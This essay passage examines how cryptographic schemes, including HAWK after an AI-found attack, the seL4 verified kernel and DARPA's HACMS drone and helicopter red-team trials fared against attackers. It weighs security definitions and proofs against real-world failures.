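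An open contest attracts weak entries, which may explain some of the first row but not the third. NIST's experts kept ten of the twelve schemes that would later fail and dropped two. Bernstein calculates that a random choice would do this badly less than 1% of the time if the schemes failed independently, but four of the ten relied on the same branch of coding theory and failed together. He also suggests that NIST may have favoured speed over security, or that its choices drew attackers' attention.

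Block ciphers were not obviously safer at first. Earlier work that Bernstein cites used the 15 entries in the AES competition to estimate that a new scheme has about a one-in-three chance of a public break within a year. Had AES faced that risk every year since 2001, its chance of lasting 25 years would have been (2/3)²⁵, or about one in 25,000. Nobody has published a practical attack on AES or any of the four finalists that lost to it, so luck alone is a poor explanation. It is more likely that the competition weeded out the weak designs early and the rest faced a much lower risk. Nobody can say how much lower, and the same calculation would have made SHA-1 look safe in 2004, after nine years without a break.

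### HAWK

In 2022 NIST called for more post-quantum signature schemes, and HAWK was among the entries. By summer 2026 it had passed two rounds and two years of expert review. About two months after it reached the third round, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to cut HAWK's key strength roughly in half.

HAWK uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The public key gives the lengths of a set of vectors in such a grid and the angles between them. The secret key is a set of short vectors with those lengths and angles, and an attacker who finds any such set can sign as the owner.

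To keep keys small and signing fast, HAWK's designers built its lattice, a regular grid of points, from powers of ζ (zeta), a root of unity: a number that gives 1 when multiplied by itself enough times. This also gives the lattice symmetries. Van Gent and Pulles had proved in 2025 that a suitable symmetry would halve the size of the problem, but they knew of none in HAWK, and NIST had asked researchers to look harder at this part of the design. The model found that replacing ζ with −ζ supplies the symmetry. The work of finding a lattice's shortest vectors grows exponentially with its dimension, and for HAWK-512 an attacker then has to find them in a lattice of 257 dimensions instead of working on the full key lattice of 1,024.

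The project took about 60 hours and $100,000 in computing. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly gave advice on project management. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, and one rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before another made it work.

*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* gives the damage in gates, using the cost model from HAWK's own specification:

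| Version | Before | After, at most | After, by the specification's heuristic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 2⁸¹ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 2¹⁴⁷ |

HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers published as a challenge. Anthropic said the attack reduced its security from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* points out that this pair of figures isn't in the technical paper, which gives 2⁶² and 2³⁸ by one measure of the work required and 2⁷⁴ and 2⁵² by another, in each case for a single step of the attack. The attack does work in practice, since it recovered working keys for two HAWK-256 challenges within hours on one server.

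Nobody can run the attack on HAWK-512, but 2¹⁰⁸ is far below the 2¹⁴³ gates that NIST set as its minimum in 2016, so HAWK-512 is broken in Bernstein's sense. Doubling the key sizes would restore the security, but small keys were much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic had told the designers about the attack in June, and they helped check the result. PostQuantum.com later reported that the designers withdrew the scheme the day after the announcement.

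Two years of review was a weaker test than it sounds. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) observes that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of tools that specialists already had. A second, weaker attack on HAWK, which took a different route, appeared in an anonymous preprint dated eleven days before Anthropic's announcement. A forum post later credited it to GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model.

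### Letting models loose on 191 schemes

*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models do this kind of work on 191 tasks, mostly drawn from entries in four NIST competitions. It turned each scheme's security definition into a game that a computer can judge. The model reads the scheme's source code and writes an attack program. A separate machine holds the secret keys and answers only the queries the definition allows. The judge reruns the program against fresh secrets, and if random guessing would win half the time, the program has to win at least 17 games out of 20.

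People had already published practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. The five models tested broke between 32 and 42 of these, though some may have recalled the published attack instead of working it out. None broke SIKE. When the models failed, they had usually identified the right weakness but ran out of time to turn it into a working program.

Four of the other 142 schemes had known attacks that were too slow for the first group, and the rest had no known practical attack. Together, the models broke 14 of the 142 at full strength. Ten of those breaks exploited mistakes in the sample code, and two exploited gaps in the written specification. The remaining two, against SpoC and KINDI, exploited flaws in the design itself.

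SpoC encrypts messages and detects tampering. One version skips its initial scrambling step when a message is empty, and two models independently discovered that this let them recover the 128-bit key with two well-chosen requests. KINDI, a scheme for sending keys, came with a security proof. Its designers left out a standard safety check to save time, relying on a false lemma that only one encrypted message could correspond to any given key. Claude Mythos 5 worked out the secret key by making small changes to encrypted messages and watching how the recipient reacted. KINDI was one of the 69 submissions, and Bernstein had counted it as unbroken, so his total of 33 broken submissions was already too low.

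### The disclosures of late 2026

Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* reports that DeepMind's AI agents and human experts found the weaknesses in early November 2026. RSA is a public-key scheme that depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. One weakness lets an attacker get around older protections for digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk. The US National Security Agency (NSA) now treats even 3072-bit RSA as a stopgap, so 1024-bit systems were already overdue for replacement.

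On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattices, which are used in NIST's main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that three of the papers support the security of lattice schemes and the fourth describes a new attack by quantum computer. A panel of cryptographers who saw the work in advance found that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the lowest security levels. They found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers, or in attacks on lattices without the extra structure that makes these standards efficient.

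For comparison, the designers of Kyber, from which NIST developed ML-KEM, estimated that existing attacks on its smallest version take between 2¹³⁵ and 2¹⁶⁵ gates. The new attack is therefore much less efficient than the old ones at any key size people use, and overtakes them only for enormous keys. It broke neither standard, but it left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in the underlying mathematics over the long run, as quoted by Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

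Two days later the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. In a joint statement with two other US agencies, it added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the accompanying guidance lists several cryptographic methods for operators to find and remove, including some that protect websites, software updates and cryptocurrencies, but that the agency didn't describe any of them as broken. NIST (2026) said the next day that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

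On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said that the NSA was not talking about the lattice papers, though many people had assumed it was. The weaknesses the two companies had separately found were in the mathematics of older cryptography, and NIST's post-quantum standards did not share them. Neither company named an algorithm. Both said they would finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of plan.

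Others have said more about the weakness, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects their comments. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred from the guidance that the weakness affects 256-bit elliptic curves, which most secure websites use. Bruce Schneier, a veteran security writer, heard from a source he trusts that P-256, the most common of these curves, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. The mathematician John D. Cook passed on speculation that the strength of an *N*-bit curve had fallen from *N*/2 bits to *N*/3. For P-256, that would be a drop from 128 bits to about 85, so an attack would take about seven trillion times less work. On 8 December, Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the flaw is in a version of elliptic-curve cryptography and can be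 exploited without a quantum computer.

Several accounts point to elliptic curves, but the size of the loss is still only rumoured. If the accounts are right, this will be a more serious failure than HAWK's, because elliptic-curve cryptography is widely used and specialists have studied it for four decades.

### Structure and muddle

SIKE, Rainbow, HAWK and probably P-256 are all public-key schemes, and several cryptographers think this is no coincidence. Green argues that a public-key scheme needs a calculation that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, with a trapdoor that lets the key's owner reverse it. Only a handful of known mathematical objects behave like this. All of them have a lot of structure, and too few researchers have studied them for anyone to be sure that no better attacks remain. Designers of symmetric ciphers such as AES, where both sides share one secret key,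 don't need a trapdoor and can make the calculation as messy as they like.

Aumasson (2026) explains in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* that designers of symmetric schemes mix operations that don't fit together, such as XOR and ordinary addition, so that no single kind of algebra describes the result. That leaves attackers with little beyond differential cryptanalysis, which researchers have already explored for decades. Aumasson is confident that language models won't break any established symmetric scheme. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, quotes Ian Cassels's remark that cryptography mixes "mathematics and muddle", and that without the muddle an attacker can turn the mathematics against its user. Cook classed RSA, elliptic curves and lattices as rich in mathematics, and AES as mostly muddle. He wrote this a week before Anthropic and OpenAI issued their statement, and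 the reports about elliptic curves fit his view well.

SHA-1 fits badly. It consists of XORs, additions, rotations and a few simple logical functions, with no trapdoor and hardly any algebra. As Aumasson himself mentions, it fell because some differences passed through it with exceptionally high probability. A hash function also has no secret key, so the attacker can see every intermediate value and adjust the messages to keep a difference on course, which someone attacking AES cannot do. Messy operations make a scheme hard to describe, but they don't guarantee that differences die out. AES is safer in this respect because its column mixing has a clean mathematical structure, which let its designers prove a limit on single chains of differences.

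The July attack on seven-round AES exploited algebraic structure, the reciprocals in the S-box, but gained no additional round. Anthropic's model did far better against LEA, an international standard for small devices that uses only additions, rotations and XORs. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of inputs and 2⁸⁶ steps. The model's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ inputs and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Against Poseidon, a hash function that its designers deliberately made algebraic, the same model improved on known attacks by less than a factor of ten. Cryptographers had spent much more effort on AES than on LEA. These are preliminary results from one model, but they suggest that the amount of past scrutiny predicts the gains at least as well as the amount of structure.

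The structure argument explains why a public-key scheme can lose most of its strength at once. Someone who finds a hidden symmetry in HAWK can use it against every key size, whereas an attacker who breaks one more round of a cipher still has to break the remaining rounds. The argument is less useful for predicting which scheme will last.

### What the definitions settled

All of these schemes made clear security claims, which made it easier to recognize when they were broken. Cryptographers could call SHA-1 broken in 2005, twelve years before anyone produced a collision, because an attack needed only 2⁶⁹ operations to find one instead of the expected 2⁸⁰. HAWK's designers did not argue that 2¹⁰⁸ operations were still out of everyone's reach, though they are. Fluri and colleagues could use a computer to check whether their attack worked. None of these breaks led to a dispute like the one over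 whether the attack on SSH lay outside its security model.

It is harder to agree on whether a scheme meets its security claim when part of that claim is vague. NIST never fully specified how to measure the difficulty of an attack that uses a great deal of memory, and some estimates put the smallest version of Kyber above NIST's minimum while others put it below. Bernstein resolved this uncertainty in Kyber's favor.

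A definition also doesn't guarantee that a scheme meets it. SIKE and KINDI were both designed to protect a key even from an attacker who could have any other message decrypted. ML-KEM is designed to do the same, and it now protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, usually alongside an older algorithm. Unlike SIKE and KINDI, ML-KEM has not been broken, although people have been attacking it and its predecessor since 2017.

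## The seL4 kernel

The operating-system kernel seL4 has a computer-checked proof that its C code follows its specification, whatever the programs running on top of it try to do. Nobody has proved AES secure, so confidence in it depends on a long record of failed attacks. The seL4 proof rests on assumptions, and most problems since 2009 have come from those assumptions or from versions of the kernel that the proof doesn't cover.

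### What a kernel bug can do

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It decides which program runs next, which memory each program may use, and which programs may communicate with each other or with devices. To do this it runs in the processor's privileged mode, where nothing restrains it. An attacker who takes over a web browser gets only what the browser was allowed to do, but one who takes over the kernel gets the whole machine, including any AES keys in its memory.

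Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. In *seL4* (2026), Gernot Heiser of UNSW Sydney, one of seL4's creators, applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which implies thousands of faults in each system. He also counts about ten critical exploits a year for Linux.

Microkernel designers reduce the risk by moving file systems, network code and device drivers out of the kernel and into programs without special privileges. The remaining kernel is about a thousandth of the size. This isn't enough, since people have found critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on microkernels.

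seL4 is a microkernel of 10,000 to 12,000 lines. It controls access with capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, and state what the holder may do with it. A program without the right capability can't touch the object. A program that has one can pass on a copy with the same or fewer rights, and can later revoke it.

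Most operating systems check who is making a request, which allows the confused deputy attack. Suppose a print service can read every file. A user who isn't allowed to see the payroll file asks the service to print it, and the service does so because its own permissions allow it. In a system built on capabilities, the user would have to give the service a capability for the payroll file, which the user doesn't have.

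seL4 treats memory in the same way. When a program asks for something that the kernel must keep track of, such as a new thread, the program has to supply the memory from its own allowance. The kernel therefore never runs out of memory, and one program can't starve another by making endless requests.

### The chain of proofs

Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *seL4*, describe the original proof, which they completed in 2009. It connects three descriptions of the kernel:

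1. The abstract specification states what each operation does but not how. Its scheduler, the part that chooses which thread runs next, takes only a few lines: pick any thread that is ready to run, or idle.
2. The executable specification fills in the method. Its scheduler searches a set of queues for the ready thread with the highest priority.
3. The C code is what runs on real machines, with all the pointers and packed data that make it fast.

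The researchers proved that each description refines the one above it, meaning that it never does anything the higher one forbids. Let *s* be a state of the more detailed version, *σ* (sigma) a state of the more abstract one, and *R* the relation that holds when the two correspond. They had to show, for every operation:

*If R(s, σ) holds and the detailed version can step from s to s′, then the abstract version can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.*

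The abstract specification allows the scheduler to pick any ready thread, so a scheduler that picks the highest-priority one satisfies it. A scheduler that always idled would also satisfy it, but the executable specification rules that out. The proof would not reveal whether a specification was loose enough to permit a useless kernel.

The model of user programs is just as important. Between calls to the kernel, a program may change any memory it can access in any way. This model already includes malicious programs, so Klein and colleagues did not try to describe them. Cryptographers take the same approach when they fix an attacker's powers without specifying the method.

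Later proofs extended the chain in both directions. At the lower end, a compiler translates the C code into machine instructions. The seL4 developers use GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably some bugs. They built tools that check GCC's output and prove that the finished binary behaves as the C code should, so they did not need to verify GCC itself.

Researchers also proved that the specification enforces three security properties, as defined on seL4's website. Integrity means that a program can't change data without permission. Availability means that it can't interfere with other programs' access to resources. Confidentiality means that it can't learn other programs' information without permission. These properties hold only if whoever sets up the system assigns capabilities sensibly. For example, two programs that can both write to the same memory are not isolated,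 whatever has been proved about the kernel.

### Buffer overflows without a list of attacks

Suppose a kernel reserves space for 16 numbers but copies in as many as a program requests. If a malicious program requests 20, the last four overwrite whatever comes next in memory. That might be the address of the instructions the kernel will run next, in which case the attacker can use this buffer overflow to take control of the kernel.

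Blocking injected code after an overflow isn't enough, because attackers can turn to return-oriented programming. The seL4 proof deals with the overflow itself. Wherever the C code reads or writes position *i* of an array with *n* places, the researchers had to prove that

*0 ≤ i < n*

in every state the kernel can reach. If the code copied 20 numbers into 16 places, they could not have finished the proof, because their model includes a program that asks for 20. They would have had to add a check. The proof doesn't mention injected code or return-oriented programming. Someone might invent a new way to exploit overflows next year, but it would still need an overflow, and the verified code has none.

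The same work rules out null pointers, use of memory the kernel has already released, division by zero and calls that never finish. Testing gives much weaker evidence. Klein and colleagues illustrate this with a one-line program that computes *x/y* if *x* is less than *y*, and *y/x* otherwise. Two tests, with *x* = 4, *y* = 2 and with *x* = 8, *y* = 16, run every part of the program and pass, but it crashes when *x* = 0 and *y* = −1.

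The seL4 team found 160 bugs while proving that the C code matched the executable specification. Most were typos and misreadings, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Testing, early use and automatic analysis had found only 16 of them.

### The price, and what it bought

The correctness proof took 11 person-years, plus about nine more for reusable tools and libraries. Designing, documenting, writing and testing the kernel took about two and a half person-years. The proof was 200,000 lines long, about 23 for every line of C, and has grown to well over a million with later additions.

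Heiser reports that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's length. If a mainstream kernel's specification were a thousand times longer than seL4's, verifying it would take 11 million person-years by the same rule. Splitting a system into independent modules would reduce that, but the parts of a kernel depend heavily on one another.

Changing the kernel also takes a lot of work, because the proof has to be repaired. Klein and colleagues added one small system call in a day and repaired the proof in less than a week. Another change affected under 5% of the code but broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

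Because of these costs, the proofs cover only some versions of seL4. The C code has been proved correct for 32-bit and 64-bit Arm, 64-bit RISC-V and 64-bit Intel processors. According to the release notes for version 14.0.0 (seL4, 2025), every Arm platform that seL4 supports has had a verified configuration since November 2025. A participant in a 2025 Hacker News discussion, *The SeL4 Microkernel*, points out that the check on the compiled binary covers Arm and 64-bit RISC-V. Intel users therefore still have to trust their compiler. The confidentiality proof covers 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, and in March 2026 Heiser expected the one for 64-bit Arm by the middle of the year.

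All these proofs assume the kernel runs on a single processor core, although almost every modern phone and laptop has several. Work on a multi-core design is under way. A version for real-time systems, which limits how much processor time each task can use, had a correctness proof on 64-bit RISC-V by July 2026. The proof for 64-bit Arm is in progress. No proof covers VT-x, Intel's hardware support for running one operating system inside another.

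### The record since 2009

The seL4 project completed its functional-correctness proof in 2009 and reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since. It also reports that nobody has found an integrity defect since it completed the integrity proofs. Developers run hundreds of tests on every change. Companies and governments have used the kernel for over a decade, including in DARPA's drone and helicopter trials.

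This record is less impressive than it sounds, because a functional-correctness defect is a difference between the code and its specification, and the proof rules those out. The record mainly shows that the researchers modelled the C language correctly and that their proof checker works. Errors in either were a real risk in 2009. The record can't show that the specification is right.

The same developers maintain seL4's verified and unverified configurations, using the same methods and much of the same code, but people keep finding defects in the unverified ones. People have also found small defects in every class of unverified code in the verified configurations. Skill and careful design alone therefore don't explain the verified code's clean record.

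*The Proof*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, lists the proof's assumptions. The developers assume that about 600 lines of assembly code, which enter and leave the kernel and control the hardware directly, are correct, as are 1,200 lines that start the system. They also assume that the code managing the processor's caches works properly, that the hardware behaves as its manual describes, and that no device overwrites the kernel's memory on its own. Klein and colleagues told would-be attackers to look at the assumptions, which is where problems have occurred.

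### Three security fixes in July 2026

In seL4 (2026), the notes to release 16.0.0, the developers describe three security flaws, two of which affected verified configurations.

One flaw let an ordinary program crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors. Programs can ask the kernel to clean part of the cache so that main memory matches it. A program could map a page of memory, remove the table that made the page reachable, and then ask the kernel to clean the page. The kernel didn't check whether the address was still valid, so the processor raised an error while running kernel code and the whole system crashed. Every earlier version of seL4 had this flaw.

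This was an assumption failure. The proof assumes that cache operations do no harm, and Klein and colleagues had written long before anyone found the flaw that this was true only if the kernel used them correctly, so the flaw doesn't count as a break inside the model. That excuse is weaker than most, because the seL4 developers were trusting code they had written themselves, while the bank that trusted its employees could not have proved them honest. An attacker could exploit the flaw with only ordinary requests to the kernel, and a user who had read that seL4 "will never crash" would have been misled.

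The notes to seL4 release 13.0.0 (seL4, 2024) had already described a similar crash on 64-bit Arm, which occurred in unverified configurations when a program asked the kernel to discard cached data for a page the program couldn't write to. The usual frameworks for building systems on seL4 don't give components the capabilities needed for either attack, but a program that manages memory for others might have them.

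The worst of the three flaws affected 64-bit Intel processors. To run a guest operating system, seL4 relies on an ordinary program called a virtual machine monitor, which handles the guest's requests. If the processor refused to start the guest, the kernel's recovery code could jump to an address chosen by the monitor and guest, so a malicious monitor and guest could together run any code in the kernel. A correctness proof would have ruled out this kind of attack, but nobody had verified the kernel's code for VT-x, Intel's virtualization feature. The flaw was present from release 13.0.0, which introduced support for 64-bit guests.

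The third flaw involved PAR_EL1, an Arm register that holds the result of looking up a memory address. The kernel failed to save and restore it properly when switching between virtual machines. With precise timing, code in one guest could overwrite a value that another was about to read. The proof assumes that the thread-switching code is correct, so this was another assumption failure, and it also affected verified configurations. The developers rated the flaw medium because the attacker could affect only one register. seL4's GitHub issues list already included a PAR_EL1 leak, apparently the same one, in the first half of 2024, so the developers seem to have left a known gap open for about two years.

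Two of the three showed that a verified configuration can fail its users while every theorem about it remains true, though none was a break inside the model. The developers described checking their assumptions as a main aim of the release. New proofs for the real-time version exposed several of the other faults they fixed.

### When the specification is wrong

In the 2025 Hacker News discussion, the user ryao said that people had found a memory corruption flaw in seL4 despite the proof. Ryao linked to pull request 243, which corrected the kernel, and pull request 453, which corrected the specification and proof.

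The public change to the specification confirms part of the claim. It concerns PageGetAddr, an operation that a program uses to request the physical address of a page of memory. The kernel is supposed to reply with one number and a header giving the reply's length. In the old specification, the operation wrote the address and the header itself, then returned an empty list to the general code that sends replies, which overwrote the header. The program received the address, but the header no longer described the message correctly.

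In *aspec*, the note that accompanies the correction, Klein (2021) writes that the old specification "correctly modeled the currently wrong behaviour in C". The code and specification contained the same mistake, so they matched and the proof succeeded. The correction changed the specifications for Arm, RISC-V and Intel processors.

Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether to call this memory corruption. Ryao argued that it was, whatever the specification said, because the kernel had overwritten data it should have preserved. Froh added that a kernel that writes where it shouldn't is unfit for safety-critical work. Veserv replied that the kernel had only overwritten a user program's register, which might make that program misbehave but doesn't damage the kernel's own memory or break the isolation between programs.

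The old specification supports Veserv on the severity. It names the current thread, which made the request, as the owner of the overwritten header, so the mistake did not let any program reach another's data. The developers also listed the fix, which covered nine operations, under "Other Changes" in the 2024 release notes rather than among the security fixes. "Memory corruption" usually suggests something an attacker can exploit, but nobody in the discussion described an attack.

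Ryao was nevertheless right that a proof doesn't protect against errors in its own specification. The code followed the specification throughout, but the kernel still gave users wrong results. In 2025 the developers fixed a similar error in yieldTo, a call in the real-time version that lets one thread give processor time to another. The call had been returning messages with content but a stated length of zero.

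Proofs about the specification can catch some of these errors. Two people independently found a fault in how the kernel handled virtual machines' timers, one of them while working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm. The overwritten header didn't violate integrity, however, because the kernel may write to the registers of a program that makes a system call.

A more direct remedy would be to prove that the specification agrees with the reference manual that programmers read. Rob Sison, a researcher at UNSW, explains in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that nobody has done this yet. Researchers have verified part of a library that runs on seL4, but they had to assume that the kernel's calls behave as the manual describes. Calls that wait for another program are especially hard, since any number of unrelated events may occur before they return. Sison reports that proofs for a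 few important cases are almost complete.

### Leaks through time, and memory that changes by itself

Hardware can also break a proof's assumptions. Caches made it possible to steal AES keys, and they also let programs on seL4 communicate when they shouldn't. Suppose one program has access to a secret, and the kernel allows no communication between it and a spy program. Without either program accessing anything it lacks permission for, the first can pass on the secret by reading certain parts of its own memory. The spy works out which parts by timing the shared cache, much as researchers did to steal the disk-encryption key.

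Spectre, disclosed in 2018, is more dangerous because the victim doesn't have to cooperate. A processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts executing that branch before it knows whether the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache. An attacker can provoke wrong guesses that make a victim fetch data from a location that depends on a secret, then work out the location by timing memory accesses. The seL4 developers added defences against Spectre and the related Meltdown attack for Intel-type processors in release 9.0.0, but the proofs don't cover them.

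Trustworthy Systems states that the confidentiality proof covers information stored inside the kernel but not timing attacks, and admits that the hardware model is known to leave out some channels. Anyone who keeps secrets on a shared machine therefore has good reason to want protection beyond what the proof covers.

Rowhammer threatens the other proofs as well. If a program reads one row of memory cells often enough, the electrical disturbance can flip bits in neighbouring rows, which might hold the kernel's record of who owns which capability. Every seL4 proof assumes that memory keeps what the kernel wrote there. A successful Rowhammer attack breaks that assumption, and Heiser says "all bets are off" when an assumption fails.

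Researchers have made more progress on timing. Their goal, which they call time protection, is to prevent any program from affecting another's timing through the hardware they share. The kernel can divide a large cache so that each program has its own part, and it can reset smaller components, such as the fastest caches and branch-prediction tables, whenever it switches programs. A reset takes longer if the previous program left more to clean up, and this difference would leak information, so the kernel starts the next program only at a fixed time.

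Qian Ge and colleagues at UNSW built this into seL4 and found that it worked as far as the hardware allowed. But the Intel-type and Arm processors they tested had no instruction for resetting many of the components, so they could not close some channels. Sison's group has since worked with ETH Zürich on Cheshire, an open RISC-V design with the missing features. One instruction resets everything inside the core and then waits for a set time, and the kernel can divide the large cache and clean it in sections.

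The proof is still unfinished. Sison (2026), in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, sets out the plan as it stood in June. The researchers published a formal definition of time protection in 2023. They then planned to prove it for the abstract specification, extend the refinement proof to carry it down, and establish it for the C code. To do this they record every memory address that the kernel touches while it works for a group of programs, and show that

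*addresses touched ⊆ addresses assigned to that group.*

If this holds, the kernel's work leaves no trace in another group's part of the cache. The initial plan isolates the groups completely. Letting them communicate without opening a new timing channel requires more design work and another proof. Even a complete proof would apply only to processors that provide the necessary instructions and execute them correctly.

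## DARPA's drone and helicopter trials

A verified kernel is only one part of a vehicle, and attackers can target the rest. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) from 2012 to 2017 to test whether designers could protect a whole vehicle. Professional hackers broke into several vehicles, researchers rebuilt the software, and the hackers tried again. HACMS is the closest thing to an experiment on whether designers can anticipate skilled attackers.

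The programme's best-known tests used two aircraft, though it also covered ground vehicles. One was a hobby quadcopter, which became the SMACCMcopter. The other was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots. The avionics company Rockwell Collins led the builders, who included Boeing, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and the seL4 researchers. Their part of the programme cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering company, ran the red team with a penetration-testing firm and Oxford University.

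### Before the rebuild

In *The HACMS program*, Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) describe the threat model they used as the programme's managers. They assumed that attackers know everything about the design and have all the source code but can't touch the vehicle, and that the hardware works correctly. They concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker could use them against many vehicles at once.

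The red team spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. It could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then fly the quadcopter itself. The team broke into the helicopter within an hour by exploiting configuration and memory errors in other companies' software, as Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. It could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere. According to *HACMS*, DARPA's own account, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune.

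The quadcopter was an easy target. Fisher and colleagues suspect that its manufacturer cared more about ensuring that somebody could always control it than about keeping strangers out. Ordinary authentication would probably have stopped that first hijacking, so comparing the old quadcopter with the new one overstates what formal verification added.

### The rebuild

The builders rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, mostly in Ivory, a language that Galois created for the purpose. Ivory has fixed-length arrays, no null pointers and no arithmetic on memory addresses, so programmers can't write the usual memory errors in it. A compiler turns the Ivory program into C. Fisher and colleagues write that the team proved the quadcopter memory-safe, but the builders' final technical report, Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017),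 describes the proof that Ivory always produces memory-safe C as work in progress. Until someone finished the proof, users had to rely on the language's design and on inspection and testing of its fairly simple compiler.

Each rebuilt aircraft had two computers. The flight computer kept the aircraft stable, while the mission computer communicated with the ground and ran the camera. seL4 ran on the mission computer and divided it into partitions. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux in one partition, and the builders assumed an attacker already controlled it. On the quadcopter, Linux could send the rest of the system only the outlines of boxes around objects the camera had detected. Commands from the ground reached the flight computer only through a component that checked whether they were authentic. An attacker who took over the radio driver could corrupt or drop messages but couldn't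 forge a valid command.

A design like this fails if a programmer accidentally connects two parts that should be separate. The builders therefore described every component and permitted connection in a formal model and checked it for security properties, including that the helicopter accepts navigation commands only from a ground station with the right level of authority. A tool called Trusted Build then generated the connecting code and settings from the model and assembled the system image, the complete software for the computer. The builders did not verify most of Trusted Build. Klein, Andronick and colleagues acknowledge in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the link between the security analysis and the proofs was still informal, so there was no overall proof that either aircraft was secure.

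Boeing's engineers rebuilt the helicopter's software in stages. They first put all the old mission software, including its Linux system, into a single virtual machine on top of seL4. Klein and colleagues point out that this step adds no security by itself, because someone who breaks into the virtual machine still controls everything that matters. Security improved when the engineers later split the software into partitions and rewrote the critical ones. The flight computer kept some of its old control code and VxWorks, a commercial operating system with no proof comparable to seL4's. The engineers accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

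### The attacks on the rebuilt aircraft

The red team had the design documents, source code and finished programs, and its members attended design meetings. At the end of the first 18-month phase, they spent six weeks looking for a way to disrupt the quadcopter by radio and found none.

At the end of the second phase, the attackers had another six weeks and tried both aircraft. They again failed to break in remotely, so the organizers gave them full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, where they could run any program. Klein and colleagues explain that this was meant to expose any assumption or interface the builders had overlooked. The attackers could wreck the camera software, but they couldn't get out of the partition or disturb the flight controls. In one test they attacked from inside the partition while the quadcopter was in the air, and it kept flying after losing its vision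 software.

A demonstration in April 2017 came closer to isolating the cause. The builders flew the quadcopter twice, once with a flaw in the wall around the Linux partition and once with the secure software. Both times attackers entered Linux through the Wi-Fi link. On the first flight they reached the memory that held the encryption keys, replaced the keys with their own and landed the quadcopter in "hostile territory". On the second flight they found only blank memory. They then crashed Linux with a program that copies itself endlessly, and the operator restarted Linux over the secure radio link within seconds.

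DARPA gives most prominence to the helicopter's final flight, on 9 February 2017. In DARPA's telling, the team was so confident that it risked the lives of two test pilots while the red team tried to hack the aircraft in mid-air. Rockwell Collins describes a more cautious event. A safety pilot could override the computers at any time, and the attacks were two that the teams had prepared in advance:

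- The red team built a USB device that posed as a keyboard and repeatedly ordered the camera to fold away. This worked on the old software. On the new software, the virus stayed trapped in the partition that recorded flight data.
- Boeing altered the camera software to lure the helicopter towards a mountain outside its permitted area, as a dishonest supplier might. A separate program checked the helicopter's position and speed and made it loiter before it crossed the boundary.

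The builders left one rewritten program out of the flight. The program determines whether the helicopter is on the ground, and they judged that demonstrating an attack on it near the ground would be needlessly risky, even with a pilot aboard. The flight showed that the protections worked on a real aircraft without impairing its handling. But it was a much weaker test of whether attackers could find something unexpected than the preceding six weeks had been.

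In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hackers' convention, and let anyone attack it. The organizers had disabled its ability to fly but let visitors do what they wanted to the camera software. The programme's manager told Air Force Magazine that nobody succeeded (*DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*). The attackers were at least new, but the magazine doesn't report how many people tried or how long they spent, so it is hard to call this a severe test in Mayo's sense.

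### What the attack catalogues contributed

Cofer and colleagues drew their requirements partly from two public catalogues, one of attack patterns and one of common software weaknesses. They used the catalogues to decide what the aircraft should guarantee, rather than as a list of techniques to defend against. One resulting requirement was that the aircraft "executes only well-formed commands from the ground station", which rules out every malformed command, including kinds that no catalogue describes.

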